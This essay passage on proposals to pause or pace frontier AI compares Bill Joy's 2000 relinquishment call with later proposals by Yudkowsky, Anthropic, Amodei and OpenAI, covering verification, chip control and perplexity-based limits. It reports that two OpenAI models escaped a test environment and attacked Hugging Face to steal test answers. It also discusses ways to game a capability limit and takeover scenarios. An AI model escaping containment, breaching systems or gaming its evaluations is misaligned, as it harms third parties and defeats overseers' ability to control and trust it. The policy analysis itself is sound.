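Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the clearest personal link between the old debate and the current calls for a halt. In the late 1990s and early 2000s he was an enthusiast for superintelligence and active on the Extropians' mailing list. He now believes that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, because developers cannot see how their models work inside.

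In 2025 Yudkowsky debated Mark Miller, a computer scientist who had helped draft the Foresight guidelines, for four hours. Christine Peterson moderated. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* reprints the Foresight Institute's account of the debate. Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty forbidding anyone to build superintelligence. Miller replied that a pause would make a singleton, a single superintelligence that no rival could check, more likely. He considered this the greatest danger and wanted to keep power spread among many people and institutions.

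The Foresight drafters argued in 2000 that a ban would leave development to the few who ignored it. Miller's argument is similar, except that he fears a monopoly more than an attack. His argument is strongest if AI improves gradually, so that competing developers stay close in capability. If a self-improving system could pull far ahead within months, a race might produce a singleton as easily as a pause.

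The second conversation was an online event on 9 January 2026, hosted by Natasha Vita-More's Human+ AI Project. It brought Yudkowsky together with More, Vita-More and the researcher Anders Sandberg. Kurzweil opened the event, and Peter Voss, who in May 2000 had found it hard to see how anyone could contain a self-improving AI, gave the introduction. Joy took part in neither this conversation nor the first. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) compared the discussion to a revival, with the same people debating the same issues as on the old mailing list.

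More argued that refusing to use AI is also a risk, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AI could help to prevent it. This is nearly the same as the "serial extinction" argument he made in 2000. The discussion also covered two ideas that Joy's critics had favoured, a "technological immune system" of vaccines and other defences, and merging with machines. Joy's fear of knowledge-enabled mass destruction came up too, in a joke called Moore's Law of Mad Science: the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months.

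Yudkowsky was much more specific than Joy about enforcement. Joy had never explained what should happen to a country that turned inspectors away. Yudkowsky wanted the United States and China to be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the treaty, and he would count the policy as a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war. But his threat works only against weaker countries, because if China or the United States cheated, the other would have to bomb a nuclear power.

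The organisers accused Yudkowsky of treating speculation as prediction. Dertouzos had made a similar complaint about Joy, whereas Kurzweil and More had accepted that the machines Joy feared were coming. The objection is reasonable against Yudkowsky's certainty, but much weaker against someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent and considers that too great a risk.

### From a six-month pause to a speed limit

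On 22 October 2025, more than 800 researchers and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (The Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025). They wanted it to last until most scientists agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. AI Safety Newsletter later put the number of signers at over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates.

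Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a more conditional proposal in *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. The company warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and develop their own successors. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", meaning work on the most capable systems. It expected to slow or pause its own development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The company wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it did not propose terms of its own.

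In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. On 28 July, after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it asks only that Washington back international work on tools that could control the pace of automated AI development. The signers did not ask anyone to stop. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

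Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to slow the improvement of their models now, without halting training. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, common standards and limits among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other company heads soon joined the call. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" on how capable new models may become.

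| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, April 2000 | The pursuit of dangerous knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | No end given |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
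| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, if other leading developers also stop or slow down | To be agreed |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Does not apply |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The speed at which models improve | When safety work has caught up |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Models beyond an agreed limit | When developers reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |

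Most of these restrictions are temporary or conditional, whereas Joy gave no end date. This answers part of the objection about lost benefits, because a patient who must wait a year for a cure loses less than one who never gets it. But a conditional ban can last indefinitely, since a cautious public might never consent, even to a system that most scientists considered safe. The signers of 2025 also put the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread statement did. More's proactionary principle forbids this.

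### Can rivals check on one another?

Joy argued that verification is as hard as telling forbidden activities from legitimate ones. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about AI, writing that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose. A large data centre is hard to hide, but the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors therefore face the same difficulty there as in a vaccine laboratory.

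Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected the destruction of each other's missiles, as proof that verification can work. The company added that such systems took decades to build and that there was less time now. The treaty is an encouraging precedent for trust between enemies, but it offers little guidance on how to inspect software.

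Amodei's embedded evaluators would work more like the supervisors that some governments place inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that their access would be comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would monitor, among other things, how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators who stay for months can learn what a project is for, which Mahley's inspectors would have struggled to do on short visits.

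The first results show how much trade secrets still limit what outside evaluators can publish. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. This is a better reason for secrecy than ordinary commercial advantage, since publishing the details might make the race faster. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement. A rival government would probably want to see the evidence for itself, which Anthropic would be least willing to allow.

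### Who would stop first?

Kurzweil and More treated competition as a reason not to give up technology, whereas the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" thought governments should act because no company could slow down alone without losing ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if they all stopped.

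If that is right, an agreement would need penalties as well as verification, because a laboratory would cheat even when it knew that the others had stopped. But Anthropic wrote that it expected to pause if others verifiably did. A company with that preference would rather stop with the others than carry on alone, so it would need only proof that they had stopped. It is hard to know whether the other laboratories share that preference, since a company that planned to cheat would also claim to want an agreement.

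The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, thinks governments are in the first position. It argues that each government would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium, that none would want to show its advanced software and hardware to foreign inspectors, and that nobody could enforce the agreement against a sufficiently powerful country. More made nearly the same argument in 2000. The group adds that people know in principle how to improve verification, and that the hard part is getting rival states to commit.

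Gordon Goldstein was more sympathetic in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, which he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an organization that takes no position on policy. He thought Anthropic was right to raise the alarm and that arms control was worth attempting even if it was unlikely to succeed. But he noted that the company's June article never mentioned China, which he considered perhaps the greatest obstacle. He thought China's interest in safeguards came largely from a wish to reduce the American lead.

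Amodei's September essay dealt with China directly. He wrote that coordinated pacing could give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That would reassure Americans, but it gives China a reason to refuse, because China would have to agree to stay behind. The 1946 talks on atomic weapons ran into a similar dispute over who should go first.

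Talks between the two governments have produced little that would slow AI down. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline can keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. In his September essay, Amodei had asked democratic governments to attempt wider coordination, though he took seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

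### The cost of waiting and the cost of enforcing

People on both sides of the present argument accept More's point that delay can kill. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still wanted to slow down because he thought even an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. He and More therefore disagree less about values than More and Joy did. They disagree mainly about how much risk a year of safety research would remove, which also determines the result of the earlier calculation of the harm from delay.

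People would also lose less from a pause at the frontier than from giving up a whole field, since they could keep using existing AI. Anthropic expected major changes in the world even if models never improved again. But the losses from a pause will grow as AI does more of the world's research. A pause in 2030 might delay many new medicines, whereas one in 2023 would have delayed only better chatbots.

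The fear of authoritarian enforcement has also returned. The Internet Governance Project wrote that an effective pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. It also worried about national security agencies reviewing new models before release, recalling that the US government had classified encryption as a weapon and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. Miller's fear of a singleton is a related concern about concentrated power.

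These warnings are strongest if AI becomes cheap to develop. As long as frontier training requires enormous data centres, governments could monitor a limited number of these centres and chip makers and leave ordinary computers alone. That would intrude on companies but hardly on private life. If a few people could one day train a dangerous system at home, governments would face the dilemma Bostrom described between tight and loose enforcement.

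### How to draw a narrow line

Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment separated dangerous designs from safe ones. This is difficult with AI, because the same training that makes a model better at designing medicines may also make it better at designing weapons. Most AI proposals therefore limit how capable systems become, or how fast they improve, instead of banning a particular type of machine. These proposals are narrow in that they leave existing AI alone, but they need a number to mark the limit.

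Pachocki suggested basing the number partly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen before. The model divides the text into pieces called tokens and assigns a probability *p* to each one before seeing it. For a text of *N* tokens:

*loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)*

*perplexity = e^loss*

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely answers. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

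A common limit would let companies compare themselves without revealing how they reached their scores. But Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the comparison can mislead. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, the first has a loss of 1 per token and the second 0.75. The second looks more capable and would reach the limit sooner. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens would correct this particular error.

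A harder problem is that models also improve after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss that just allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

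On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. As Lorica explained, companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods. They might then improve very quickly once the limit rose.

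Developers could also cheat a limit on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) noted in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still thought the limit would be good, though less so than other ways of slowing AI, and would combine it with other measures.

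A numerical limit is more precise than "more powerful than GPT-4", which Kurzweil called too vague in 2023, but it measures danger only indirectly. The central Foresight rule was better in this respect because it directly addressed the feared outcome, machines copying themselves in the wild. Nobody has found an equally direct test for an AI that its developers cannot control.

### Chips, files and the danger to the owner

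Joy expected attackers to need knowledge but no rare materials or large facilities. That is wrong for frontier AI in 2026, which depends on enormous stocks of specialised chips. According to Goldstein, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, and a pause would be unenforceable without control of the chip supply chain. In this respect AI looks more like the atomic bomb than like engineered germs. The 1946 plan proposed controlling uranium mines for a similar reason.

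Joy's description fits better once a model exists. A trained model is a file, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did, so anyone who steals the file has most of what the developer paid for. Better methods also reduce the need for chips. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, though he still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given system by three quarters each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after five years. Controlling chips may therefore let governments enforce a pause for some years, but not permanently.

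Joy mostly feared that people would misuse machines or release them by accident, whereas many supporters of an AI pause fear that a careful, well-meaning company will lose control of its own system. This difference weakens More's comparison with unilateral disarmament. A country that gives up a weapon is vulnerable to those who keep it, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else. Yudkowsky sees superintelligence much as biologists see mirror bacteria, which would not protect whoever made them.

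Amodei disagrees. He believes developers can build powerful AI safely, and that such AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He thinks giving up the technology would leave democracies exposed, as More warned in 2000. So to judge whether More's argument applies to AI, a reader first has to decide whether developers can control what they are building.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence for each view. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, which fits Kurzweil's claim that defences develop alongside computer viruses. But OpenAI took days longer to connect the attack with its own tests. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of AI agents with similar faults could take over machines across the internet.

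### When developers ask for limits

Joy had not worked on assemblers or engineered germs, so he was asking other people to give up their research. Many of the people who now want to slow AI are building it. They know the technology better than he knew genetics, and restraint would cost them money. They also have a stake in which rules governments choose.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported both kinds of suspicion about Anthropic's June article. The article appeared a week after the company, then valued at $965 billion, had filed to go public, and some observers wondered whether the warning was meant to stir up excitement. David Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking regulations that would slow its rivals, which it denied. In February, the company had dropped a promise never to train a system without first guaranteeing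 that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead. More had made the same objection to partial relinquishment in 2000.

Meanwhile, AP (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This makes the company's warnings harder for outsiders to test, but it does not prove that they are insincere, because a company that believed it was useless to stop while others continued would behave in the same way.

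Amodei also thinks the timing of a pause matters. In his view the 2023 proposal "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying them to make later ones safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The same objection applies to Joy, who wanted to stop work on assemblers when there were none to study. Lewis made a similar criticism of the early Foresight rules.

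Joy would answer that restraint is easiest before a race begins. By 2026 developers had dangerous behaviour to study, but they also had much more money at stake and strong competitors in China. A pause can therefore be very hard to arrange by the time it is useful. The biologists who gave up mirror bacteria avoided this problem because they could work out the danger on paper. Researchers agreed far less about the danger of AI in 2023, and an early pause would have had to rest on a forecast, as Joy's proposal did.

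So far the US government has chosen an approach closer to More's than to Joy's. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." More preferred self-regulation to global rules, whereas Joy wanted compulsory inspections of companies.
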